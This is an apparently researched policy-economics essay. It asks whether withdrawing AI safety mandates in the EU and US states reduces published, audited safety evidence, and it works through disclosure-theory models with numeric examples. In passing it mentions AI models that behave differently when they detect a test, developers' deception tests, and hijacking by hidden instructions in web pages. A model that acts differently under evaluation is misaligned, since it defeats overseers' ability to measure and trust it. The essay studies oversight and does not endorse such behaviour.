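# Does removing a legal mandate raise or lower the supply of verifiable AI safety properties?

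## What counts as a verifiable safety property, and which AI mandates are being withdrawn

A verifiable safety property is a safety-related feature of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that someone other than the developer can check. Examples include test results, marks showing that a machine made an image, and logs of what a system did. A company's statement that it takes safety seriously does not qualify, because nobody outside the company can verify it.

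Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws that require companies to supply such proof. A mandate is any legal duty of this kind, whether to test, disclose, mark, log or undergo an audit. Lawmakers have also begun to withdraw mandates. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and members of both houses of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. In January 2025 the White House had already withdrawn the 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report test results to the government.

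Some people expect developers to keep offering proof of safety after a mandate is withdrawn, and perhaps to offer more, because it helps them sell. Others think most of this proof exists only because the law requires it and will disappear with the mandate.

### Evaluations, provenance marks and audit trails

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts a model that gives "expert-level assistance" in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon among its catastrophic risks. To test for that, a developer might give the model several hundred laboratory problems, have specialists grade the answers against a fixed key, and compare the score with that of trained biologists. An outsider can check the result by running the problems again, but only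 with access to the model, the questions, the key and the settings, such as how many attempts the model had and whether it could search the web. Developers usually publish evaluations in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A model card is a short standard description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

A provenance mark is a watermark or signed metadata showing that AI made or altered some content. Suppose an image generator attaches a file to every picture, naming the program that made it, and signs the file with the developer's private cryptographic key. A newspaper that receives the picture can test the signature with the matching public key, without the developer's help. If the signature is valid, the file came from that developer and nobody has changed it since. A missing mark proves little, because a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata.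 A watermark is in the pixels and survives more handling, but reading it requires a detector, which only the developer might have.

An audit trail is a set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct what a system did and who approved it. If a lender's software rejects a loan application, for example, a good record would include the applicant's data as the software received it, the model version, its score, and the name of the employee who confirmed the rejection. An investigator can then run the same version on the same data and check whether it gives the same score. The company that writes the log normally stores it too, so this check is only as reliable as the log's protection against later edits.

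### Four stages of supply

The supply of proof has four stages. First, someone must produce it by running the test or keeping the log. The developer may then disclose it. An independent body may check or certify it, which is usually called third-party assurance. Finally, the proof may be in a form that lets buyers compare one seller's result with another's.

Repealing a mandate can move the stages in different directions. Suppose a law requires ten developers to run the same hazard test, publish the score and hire an auditor, and the legislature then repeals it. All ten may keep running the test because their own engineers need the answer. Seven still publish, some in longer reports than before, so the number of published pages may rise. But each of the seven now uses its own version of the test, so a buyer can no longer rank them. Only two keep the auditor. Anyone who counted only reports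 would conclude that repeal did little harm, even though independent checking has fallen by four fifths.

Colorado made a similar change on paper. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the 2024 act drew criticism for its broad risk-management duties and impact assessments. The law that replaced it shifted toward transparency, disclosure and consumer rights. Vivek (2026) sets out the new duties in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the Colorado legislature. A business that uses automated technology in consequential decisions must tell consumers when they interact with it. After an adverse outcome, it must give them an easy way to request more information about the model and its inputs, and it must respond within 30 days. The law now requires less analysis inside companies and more disclosure to the person affected by a decision. That disclosure covers only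 one decision, whereas an impact assessment, which the new law no longer requires, could show whether the system treats whole groups worse than others.

The EU made a smaller change of this type. Providers may treat an AI system as not high-risk if it falls within a listed high-risk use but poses no significant risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they must still document the assessment behind that decision, and authorities can request it. The regulation removes two items from the information these providers enter in the EU database, so they still produce the assessment but disclose slightly less.

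It also matters who receives a disclosure. Large developers in Illinois will have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. The act that requires this also exempts the summaries, incident reports and unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom of information law, so the state receives this proof but buyers cannot use it.

Comparability lags even where a mandate exists. The EU counted on harmonized standards, which are common technical specifications. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards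 for general-purpose models.

### What a mandate can demand

A duty to test makes a company produce evidence that it might otherwise never have. A duty to disclose what is known covers only existing results, so a developer that has not run a test has nothing to publish and may prefer not to run one. A duty to be audited adds an outside check. A minimum standard bans the sale of products below a set level of quality, even if the seller describes them honestly.

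The Illinois act combines several of these. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and sets the threshold at training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. For each new model, they must publish machine-readable summaries of the assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. An independent auditor checks each year whether the company complied. The company pays the auditor, but may not tie the fee to the findings.

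These provisions set no score that a model must reach. Each developer picks its own tests and thresholds. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company followed its plan, but this does not show that the model is safe. Two audited companies may also have measured different things.

The minimum standard now in force is in Europe. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and their providers have no adequate safeguards in place. Disclosure does not remedy a breach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, which would also be a minimum standard.

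American states have mostly avoided setting floors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison covering the period to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. This makes the effect of any later repeal harder to test. If a statute only writes down what companies already do, repealing it may change nothing for a year or two, and that lack of change would be poor evidence that buyers are paying for proof.

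### Repeal, delay, non-enforcement and pre-emption

A government can lift a mandate in several ways that affect a company's plans differently. Repeal removes the duty. Delay keeps the duty but postpones the date. Under non-enforcement, the duty remains in law but the authorities do not act on it. Under pre-emption, a federal law or order displaces state law.

Colorado tried most of these on one statute, the AI Act (SB 24-205). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the governor signed the act in May 2024, and it was to take effect in February 2026 until the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189,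 which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one effective 1 January 2027.

Enforcement of the replacement may be lenient at first, because the state's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind anyone later, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants the delay, but the objection is sound. A company that cannot rely on leniency has to prepare anyway, so announced non-enforcement probably removes less proof of safety than repeal does.

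The EU delayed its rules, saying that the standards and national authorities were late and that this made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU only gained time. This underrates the effect of one clause, which exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore gives companies sixteen more months to launch exempt systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Because software changes often, other systems may lose the exemption over time, but some will never have to comply.

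A delayed mandate is also poor evidence of what developers would do if no mandate were coming, because a developer may keep testing in 2026 if it expects a duty in 2027.

Federal pre-emption, in which Congress would override state laws with national standards, has so far only been proposed. The Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a new draft that followed on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), while federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Federal AI Regulation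 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

Illinois will require one audit a year, starting in 2028. A federal law like the House draft would cancel that mandate but could still lead to more audited proof than before. Similarly, the Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI firms. The rival predictions are about removing state mandates without replacing them, which neither draft would do.

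### The law in December 2026

US states are still adding mandates for frontier models. California's SB 53, the first, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the compliance site AI Law Tracker. Illinois modeled its law on those two, and the governor signed it in early July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois law also requires a yearly audit, which California and New York do not, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $3 million maximum is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

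Colorado's law instead concerns automated decisions about people. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in late November that the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the state never implemented the old one. The EU AI Act covers both fields. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, exam grading and software for robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses.

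| Law or draft | Main duties | Status on 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish risk assessments, report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 | Center Forward |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier safety duties, no audit | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | AI Law Tracker, Latham & Watkins |
| Illinois SB 315 | File a disclosure statement, report incidents, publish a framework and test summaries, undergo a yearly audit | Enacted; first duties from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
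| Colorado SB 24-205 | Risk management, impact assessments | Repealed in May 2026; never applied | Zweifel-Keegan, Lathrop GPM |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, information after adverse decisions, correction of data, human review | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 | Vivek, Zweifel-Keegan |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties on model providers | Applies since 2 August 2025 | European Parliament |
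| EU AI Act, marking of AI content | Machine-readable provenance marks | Applies since 2 August 2026; for generators already on the market, since 2 December 2026 | European Union |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Risk management, records, conformity assessment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | European Union |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | The same | Postponed to 2 August 2028 | European Union |
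| House draft (Obernolte and Trahan) | Federal risk disclosure and audits; three-year bar on state laws on model development | Draft of 4 June 2026; not enacted | Roll Call, Tech Times |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block models, override of state laws | Draft, reported in September 2026; not enacted | Stan |

No frontier mandate in the table has run for several years and then ended. The closest American case is a federal rule on model cards for health software. Most of the evidence on the effects of removing a mandate must therefore come from theory, experiments and other industries.

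### What still binds a developer without a mandate

General laws against deception remain when a disclosure mandate is withdrawn. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the states have similar consumer-protection statutes. A developer that publishes an invented test score breaks these laws whether or not it had a duty to publish. But the laws apply to what a seller claims or misleadingly leaves out of a claim, so a seller that makes no claim usually has little to fear. They help keep published safety evidence honest but do nothing to make developers publish it. Illinois has gone further by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban is part of the state's frontier AI law, so a federal override would probably remove it along with the duties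 to disclose.

Liability can encourage developers to keep records but discourage them from testing. Under Colorado's new law, developers and the businesses that use their systems can both be liable for violating the state's existing anti-discrimination act, each in proportion to its fault. A developer is not liable if the business used the system for a purpose the developer had not intended, advertised or contracted for. The law therefore gives developers a reason to record what their systems are for, without requiring any tests. But a test that reveals a defect can be used in court as proof that the company knew about it.

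Buyers can also set enforceable requirements by contract. A bank that licenses a model can demand test results, access to logs and the right to send in auditors. The evidence then belongs to the bank, and smaller customers with less bargaining power may never see it.

The supply of verifiable safety properties can hold steady after a repeal because a mandate somewhere else still applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that three similar state laws already amount to a de facto national standard, because developers release the same frontier models everywhere. If New York repealed its law, California's would still make the same companies publish. Similarly, a company that has to mark its image generator's output in Europe may find it simpler to mark everything.

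### Two predictions and what would count for them

The optimistic prediction is that sellers will provide verifiable safety properties because some buyers will pay more for them or prefer sellers that offer them. In the strongest version, buyers treat silence as a bad sign. The best developer publishes, the next best then publishes so that buyers do not think it is worse than it is, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this unraveling. The pessimistic prediction is that buyers do not notice silence, or do not care enough to pay more. Each seller has a disclosure threshold, a level of quality below which it would rather stay silent, and without a mandate that threshold would be so high that most developers would publish nothing of substance.

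Good system cards from the three market leaders fit both predictions, since leaders have the best results to show. Mid-ranked developers provide a better test. The optimists are right if developers with mediocre results keep publishing them where no other law compels it, some pay for outside checks voluntarily, and rivals that don't publish lose customers or have to cut prices. The pessimists are right if mid-ranked developers stop publishing and keep their customers, auditors lose clients once the duty ends, and the results that still appear are mostly flattering and no longer on a common scale.

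The measure should be the share of developers at each stage, because in a growing industry the number of reports can rise while the share of companies that publish one falls. It should also cover more than the first months after a mandate ends. A decline may take a year or two to show, because audit contracts run until they expire and safety teams stay in their jobs for a while.

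## Theory: when sellers disclose without being told to

The optimistic prediction comes from an argument that two economists published separately in 1981. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) explains it with a box of apples. A shopper can see that the box holds at most 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the label vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the shopper concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the shopper concludes that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

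### Unraveling, round by round

Suppose many developers sell AI models, with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish proof of it for free. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect, so a model with a proven score of 70 sells for 70.

If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average and pay 50 for every model. Each developer who scores above 50 then gains by publishing. The developers who stay silent now all score between 0 and 50, so buyers pay them only 25. Those between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing too, which lowers the price for silent developers' models to 12.5. In the third round, those between 12.5 and 25 publish, and the price falls to 6.25. After ten rounds, only developers below about 0.1 are still silent.

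The end point also follows from one equation. Let T be the disclosure threshold, the score at which a developer earns the same either way. Publishing earns it T. Silence earns it the average of the silent group, which runs from 0 to T:

T = T/2

Only T = 0 solves this, so everyone discloses except perhaps the very worst developer, whose silence reveals its score anyway.

Unraveling does not depend on competition. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who deals with each customer only once. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer assumes the worst about any missing data, the salesman has no reason to hide it.

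Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing to a law against lying. He thought such a law could even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits publish so much that buyers cannot find what matters. On this view, repealing an AI disclosure mandate would not hurt buyers as long as the laws against deception stayed in force. But Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and he asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

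Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the unraveling result and note that unraveling can stop if any of them fails. The ones that matter most for AI evaluations are that disclosure is free and checkable, that buyers know the seller has the evidence and interpret silence correctly, and that all buyers rank quality in the same order and will pay for more of it.

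### When disclosure has a cost

Suppose publishing costs c. A developer at the threshold then keeps T − c if it publishes and still earns T/2 if it stays silent:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If disclosure costs 10, the threshold for disclosing is 20. A developer with a score of 15 would keep 5 after publishing, but it earns 10 by staying silent, because 10 is the average score of the silent developers, who range from 0 to 20. If disclosure costs 50 or more, nobody discloses. This is the uniform case of a model that Verrecchia published in 1983. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* derives the model for any distribution of quality.

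A developer that has already run an evaluation can write up the result with little extra work, but publishing it may have larger drawbacks. A detailed report on a weapons test could help someone misuse the AI model, reveal to competitors how the developer trained it, or give a plaintiff evidence. Some of these drawbacks are greater when the result is worse, which would raise the threshold further. Smith mentions that economists often criticize the economic model for assuming the same disclosure cost at every quality level.

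Whether a seller discloses also depends on how large the cost is relative to its sales. A $200,000 report adds 20 cents per customer for a developer with a million customers and $1,000 per customer for a vendor with 200. If this cost were the only obstacle, small vendors would stop publishing after repeal, while the largest developers would continue.

Dranove and Jin describe Grubb's argument that a seller with a high score today may stay silent for fear of having to disclose a lower one later. Similarly, a developer that publishes a hazard test for one model will have trouble explaining why the next model's report leaves it out.

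Buyers may also care only a little about safety. If they pay v for each point of quality instead of 1, the equation becomes vT − c = vT/2, and the threshold is 2c/v. With a cost of 10, buyers who pay half as much per point raise the threshold from 20 to 40. If they pay a fifth as much, it reaches 100 and nobody publishes. When disclosure is free, even slight interest from buyers leads to full unraveling, but when it costs something, the result depends on how much buyers will pay for safety. This weakens the case for expecting voluntary disclosure in AI, because much of the harm that hazard tests measure would fall on people who never bought the model.

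### When outsiders cannot check the result

In both 1981 papers, sellers cannot lie. AI evaluations only partly meet this condition, because outsiders often lack the access needed to repeat them. Buyers then have to rely on the law against deception, which can punish an invented score more easily than a flattering choice of settings.

Imprecise tests also weaken the incentive to disclose. According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia showed in 1990 that the threshold for disclosure falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. If a model's test score changes greatly with the wording of the prompt, buyers learn less from a missing score, and the developer loses less by leaving it out.

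Where buyers cannot verify quality at all, Grossman suggested warranties instead. If the seller will fully compensate a buyer for any failure, the buyer no longer needs to know how likely failure is. A warranty could work for a billing error by an AI agent, but not for a catastrophe, because the damage would exceed what the developer could pay.

### Untested, or tested and bad

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price but not help competitors. He argued that investors cannot be sure a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

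Let p be the share of developers that have no test result. Their models are of average quality, 50, and they cannot publish. The other developers publish if they score above T. The silent group then consists of all the untested developers and of the tested ones below T, who average T/2. Buyers pay the average of the whole group, and a developer at the threshold earns exactly that price:

T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

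Multiplying out gives

(1 − p)T² + 200pT − 10,000p = 0

and the positive solution is

T = 100√p / (1 + √p)

If 90% of developers have evidence, p is 0.1 and the threshold is about 24. If only half have evidence, the threshold is about 41. The threshold stays below 50 because an above-average developer always earns more by publishing than by being mistaken for an untested one.

At p = 0.1, about 32% of developers are silent: 10% have nothing to publish, and nearly 22% are hiding a bad score. Buyers pay 24 for the models with hidden scores, although these are worth only 12 on average. Even a little doubt about who has tested therefore benefits the worst sellers a lot.

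A developer that has not tested its model would like to say so, but it has no way to prove it. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter explicitly assume this in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*. Sometimes, though, it later becomes clear that managers were withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988) point out in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* that if investors learn bad news from another source and the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers must have been withholding it. The same would apply to a developer that answers an outside report of a dangerous flaw with its own milder results from six months earlier.

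Whether buyers know that the evidence exists depends on the seller. They can reasonably assume that a frontier developer has tested whether its new model could help someone make biological weapons, but they can assume much less about a small vendor whose program sorts job applications. If the law requires testing, everyone knows that each law-abiding developer has a result. Once the mandate is repealed, buyers lose that certainty, and a developer with bad results can withhold them and pass for one that never tested, even if every developer still tests.

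Developers also run evaluations in batches, which makes it easier to hide bad results. In Milgrom's main result, buyers can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know". He also found that when buyers can take in only a few results, the seller reports the most favorable ones. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and scores 5, 15, 25 and so on to 95, an average of 50. It publishes the best three, which average 85. A buyer who knows that there were ten tests can assume that the other seven scores lie between 0 and 75, and will estimate the overall average at about 52, close to the true figure. A buyer who thinks there were only three tests will estimate it at 85. Outsiders can rarely count the tests that an AI developer ran but did not report.

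### Buyers who misread silence

Now suppose that every developer has a result and can publish it for free, but some buyers never wonder why a score is missing. Levin, Peck and Ye (2005), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, describe a model of this kind by Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, in which naive buyers treat a silent seller as an average one. Let n be the share of naive buyers, who value a silent developer's model at 50. The others value it correctly at T/2. If the market price is the weighted average of the two valuations, the threshold is where

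T = 50n + (1 − n)(T/2), so T = 100n / (1 + n)

The threshold is about 33 if half the buyers are naive and about 9 if a tenth are. Experiments can measure how many people make this mistake.

Buyers find a seller's silence suspicious only if they know what the seller could have disclosed. Grossman made a related point about houses, which can have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask. He thought this was presumably why broad disclosure laws exist. A hospital buying an AI system can ask for its error rate on X-rays, but it is unlikely to ask whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, unless someone has told the hospital that models can do this.

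Other buyers notice a disclosure but cannot interpret it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) showed that if too few customers understand a disclosure, the seller may not make it at all. A mandate then helps the customers who understand, makes no difference to the rest and harms the seller. Fishman and Hagerty expect mandates in markets where product information is hard to understand.

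AI evaluation results can be hard for buyers to interpret. A high score on a virology test could mean that a model is useful to a vaccine laboratory, dangerous if misused, or both. A purchasing officer who sees only the score cannot tell whether to pay more or less for the model. Large buyers with technical staff, such as banks and governments, are therefore best able to use evidence that sellers disclose voluntarily.

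### Competition and different tastes

Levin and colleagues found that two competing firms disclose less than a monopolist that owns both products, when the products suit different buyers' tastes as well as differing in quality. Quality runs from 0 to 1. At a disclosure cost of 0.1, their formulas imply that a competing firm discloses if its product's quality is above 0.61, while the monopolist discloses its better product if that product's quality is above 0.38.

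Competing firms disclose less than a monopolist because each gains less from a good report. If buyers raise their estimate of one firm's quality by 0.3, that firm can raise its price by only 0.1, and its market share grows by five percentage points. A monopolist selling both products could raise their average price by 0.15. A market with a few rival frontier developers may therefore produce less voluntary evidence than one with a single dominant company. The difference disappears when disclosure is free, because the minimum quality at which firms disclose then falls to zero in both markets.

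In other models, firms stay silent even when disclosure is free. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, study two firms with different locations and either high or low quality. Some buyers only want adequate quality, and others always want more. With certain mixes of buyers, proof of high quality makes the two products closer substitutes, buyers become more sensitive to price, and both firms earn less. Even a high-quality firm may then prefer not to disclose. Two AI developers could face this problem if each has loyal customers in a different field. Once both prove that their models are safe enough for hospitals, any hospital can use one developer's offer to bargain down the other's price.

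Hotz and Xiao use their result to explain why industries fight disclosure rules, as American car dealers did in 1976 over used-car inspections. If most sellers gained from disclosure, their trade associations would have little reason to object. The lobbying is suggestive, but it could also simply mean that firms dislike the paperwork.

Firms may also signal quality through prices instead of disclosing it. *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition* (Janssen and Roy, 2011) models two competing firms whose buyers judge a product by its price when they see no proof of quality. A firm that undercuts its rival then appears to sell poor goods, so neither firm cuts prices, and both earn more than they would after disclosing. When buyers would pay less extra for high quality than it adds to production costs, neither firm discloses in the only symmetric outcome,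 however small the cost of disclosure. For AI, this would require buyers to treat a cheap model as an unsafe one. That seems doubtful, because buyers can probably infer more from price about a model's size and abilities than about its safety.

The assumption that all buyers rank quality alike is probably the least realistic for AI. A school wants a chatbot that refuses to explain how to break into a computer, while a security company wants one that explains it well. A test result that attracts one would deter the other, so neither can assume that a missing result is the worst possible. Unraveling should work better for properties that every buyer wants, such as resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions in a web page.

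Voluntary disclosure can also fail across a whole industry. Dranove and Jin note that every cigarette maker was reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others. A safer brand could have gained customers from its rivals, but the comparison would have reminded smokers that all brands were dangerous. The AI developer with the best result on a test of deception might stay silent for the same reason if that result is still alarming.

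### When disclosure is excessive

Voluntary disclosure can fall short of full disclosure and still be more than is good for society, as Jovanovic argued in 1982. In the example with a cost of 10, all developers would sell at 50 if none published. When disclosure is voluntary, the top 80% publish and sell for 60 on average, while the silent 20% sell for 10. The average price is still 50, but each developer that publishes has spent 10, which averages 8 across all developers. Buyers are no better off, because they pay what they expect to receive in either case, so the spending only shifts revenue from worse developers to better ones.

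A mandate raises the average cost from 8 to 10 because the bottom fifth of sellers must also publish. Under these assumptions, repeal saves money. Jovanovic also showed that a small subsidy for sales without disclosure would improve welfare. Levin and colleagues likewise found that firms disclose more than is best for society. But consumers in their model gain from every increase in disclosure, which helps explain why consumer groups ask for mandates.

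This is a weak argument for repealing AI safety mandates. In the example, information changes only prices, but a published hazard test can also lead a hospital to choose another model, a developer to fix a defect, or a government to prepare for a new kind of attack. Many who benefit are not customers, so prices do not reflect their gain. The argument is stronger against tests that nobody would act on, and a badly written mandate could require many of them.

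### What repeal would remove

The formulas predict the effect of repealing a duty to publish existing results. The calculation below assumes that everyone obeyed the duty and that repeal does not change who tests, although it may well.

| Obstacle to unraveling | Disclosure threshold | Developers publishing under the duty | Developers publishing after repeal | Average published score after repeal |
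|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Publishing costs 10 | 20 | 100% | 80% | 60 |
| 10% have no evidence | 24 | 90% | 68% | 62 |
| Half of buyers take silence as average | 33 | 100% | 67% | 67 |
| 50% have no evidence | 41 | 50% | 29% | 71 |
| Publishing costs 10 and 50% have no evidence | 52 | 50% | 24% | 76 |

In every row, the reports that disappear come from the worst developers. Under the duty, the average published score is 50. After repeal, it rises to between 60 and 76 whenever there is an obstacle, so someone who read only the published reports would think the industry had improved, although no model has become safer.

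Repeal removes more reports when there is more doubt about which developers have tested. It removes about a quarter of reports when 10% of developers have no evidence, and about two fifths when half have none.

The average developer still publishes when it faces a single obstacle of moderate size, as the optimists expect, but two obstacles together can keep it from publishing. With a publishing cost of 10 and half of developers untested, the left side of Dye's equation becomes T − 10, and the equation reduces to T² + 180T − 12,000 = 0, which gives a threshold of about 52. If half the buyers are also naive, the threshold rises to about 56. The obstacles to publishing AI evaluations probably occur together, particularly among smaller vendors, so the theory supports the pessimists more strongly for smaller vendors than for frontier developers.

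These models may underestimate how often sellers disclose bad news. Smith reports that company managers often disclose it voluntarily, and cites a 2020 finding by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that they do so more often than standard disclosure models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candor or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late, whereas in the models they care only about today's price. A developer that expects to sell to the same banks and governments for years has similar reasons to publish a poor result, especially if an outside researcher is likely to find the problem anyway.

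## Theory: when the property must first be produced

The disclosure models take the share of developers with test results as given. In practice, developers choose whether to run a test, and their choice depends on what they must do with the result. A law that forces them to publish bad results can therefore lead them to run fewer tests.

### Why a duty to disclose can stop testing

Suppose an AI model is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 20 if it is not. The chance that it is safe is 0.6, so an untested model is worth 68 on average. The developer does not know whether the model is safe until it runs a test, and buyers cannot see whether it has run one.

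The law says that anyone who has a result must publish it, but it does not require a test. Buyers then know that a silent developer has not tested, and they pay 68. A developer that tests can expect

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

The test adds nothing to expected revenue, so a developer that cares only about revenue will not pay for one, however cheap it is.

If the legislature repeals the duty, a developer with a bad result can stay silent. When nobody else tests, buyers still pay a silent developer 68, so a developer that tests can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 68 = 87.2, a gain of 19.2. When everyone else tests, buyers assume a silent developer failed the test and pay it 20. A developer that tests can then expect 68, a gain of 48 over not testing.

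All developers therefore test if the cost is below 19.2, and none do if it is above 48. In between, both outcomes are stable. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) found the same pattern for products whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All firms test when a test costs less than 1/8, none do when it costs more than 1/2, and both outcomes are stable in between. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) showed that a disclosure duty can discourage testing even when the test is free.

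A duty to disclose reduces a firm's incentive to test by less if the firm can use the result to set a better price. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that can do this because their customers value the product differently. Suppose these valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100, production is free, and the product's expected harm is equally likely to be 0 or 40. At its best price, the firm earns 25 per potential customer if everyone knows the harm is 0, 9 if everyone knows it is 40, and 16 if nobody knows. Under the duty, testing raises the firm's average earnings from 16 to 17. Without the duty, testing raises them by 4.5 if no other firm tests and by 8 if all others do. Developers also test because their engineers need the results, so repealing a pure disclosure duty would probably increase testing by less than the first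 example suggests.

### How repeal can tip a market

Now suppose the law requires every developer to test. Let t be the share that goes on testing after repeal. In the first example, the gain from a test is

19.2 / (1 − 0.6t)

A test that costs 30 pays off only while more than 60% of developers run one. Right after repeal, everyone still tests, so the gain from testing is 48 and each developer has a reason to continue. But if half of them drop the test from the next year's budget, the gain falls to about 27 and the other half stop too, even though buyers value safety as much as before. A developer that then resumed testing alone would gain 19.2 at a cost of 30.

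The outcome depends on what buyers believe, since they cannot see who tests. If they read that developers are cutting their safety teams, they will find a missing result less suspicious, which lowers the reward for testing. A mandate that has run for years might leave buyers expecting serious developers to test, which could keep the market at the better outcome. Colorado's 2024 act never applied, so it could not create that expectation.

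Let p be the chance that a model is safe and D the difference in value between a safe model and an unsafe one. All developers test if testing costs less than p(1 − p)D, and none do if it costs more than pD. Between these limits, the market can tip either way. With p at 0.95 and D still at 80, the limits are 3.8 and 76. The range is wide because, when failures are rare, buyers have little reason to suspect a developer that reports no test result if nobody tests, but strong reason if everybody does. Whether developers run hazard tests that nearly every model passes is therefore especially likely to depend on habit or law.

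Testing costs, like publishing costs, weigh more on small companies. Take a vendor that sells 1,000 licenses at about $1,000 each, to buyers who would pay $40 more for a safe product than for an unsafe one. If 60% of such products are safe, the vendor will always test if testing costs less than $9,600 and never test if it costs more than $24,000. For a developer with sales of $500 million and the same proportions, the limits are $4.8 million and $12 million.

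The order of repeal also matters. If a legislature removes the duty to test but keeps the duty to publish results, silence again means "untested", and the gain from testing drops to zero. In this example, removing both duties would preserve more testing than removing only the duty to test.

### What the developer already suspects

A law can also require a developer to disclose how much testing it did. In the first example, such a law removes the incentive to test. Buyers pay 68 for a model they know is untested and 20 for one they know was tested but has no published result, so a developer gains nothing by testing.

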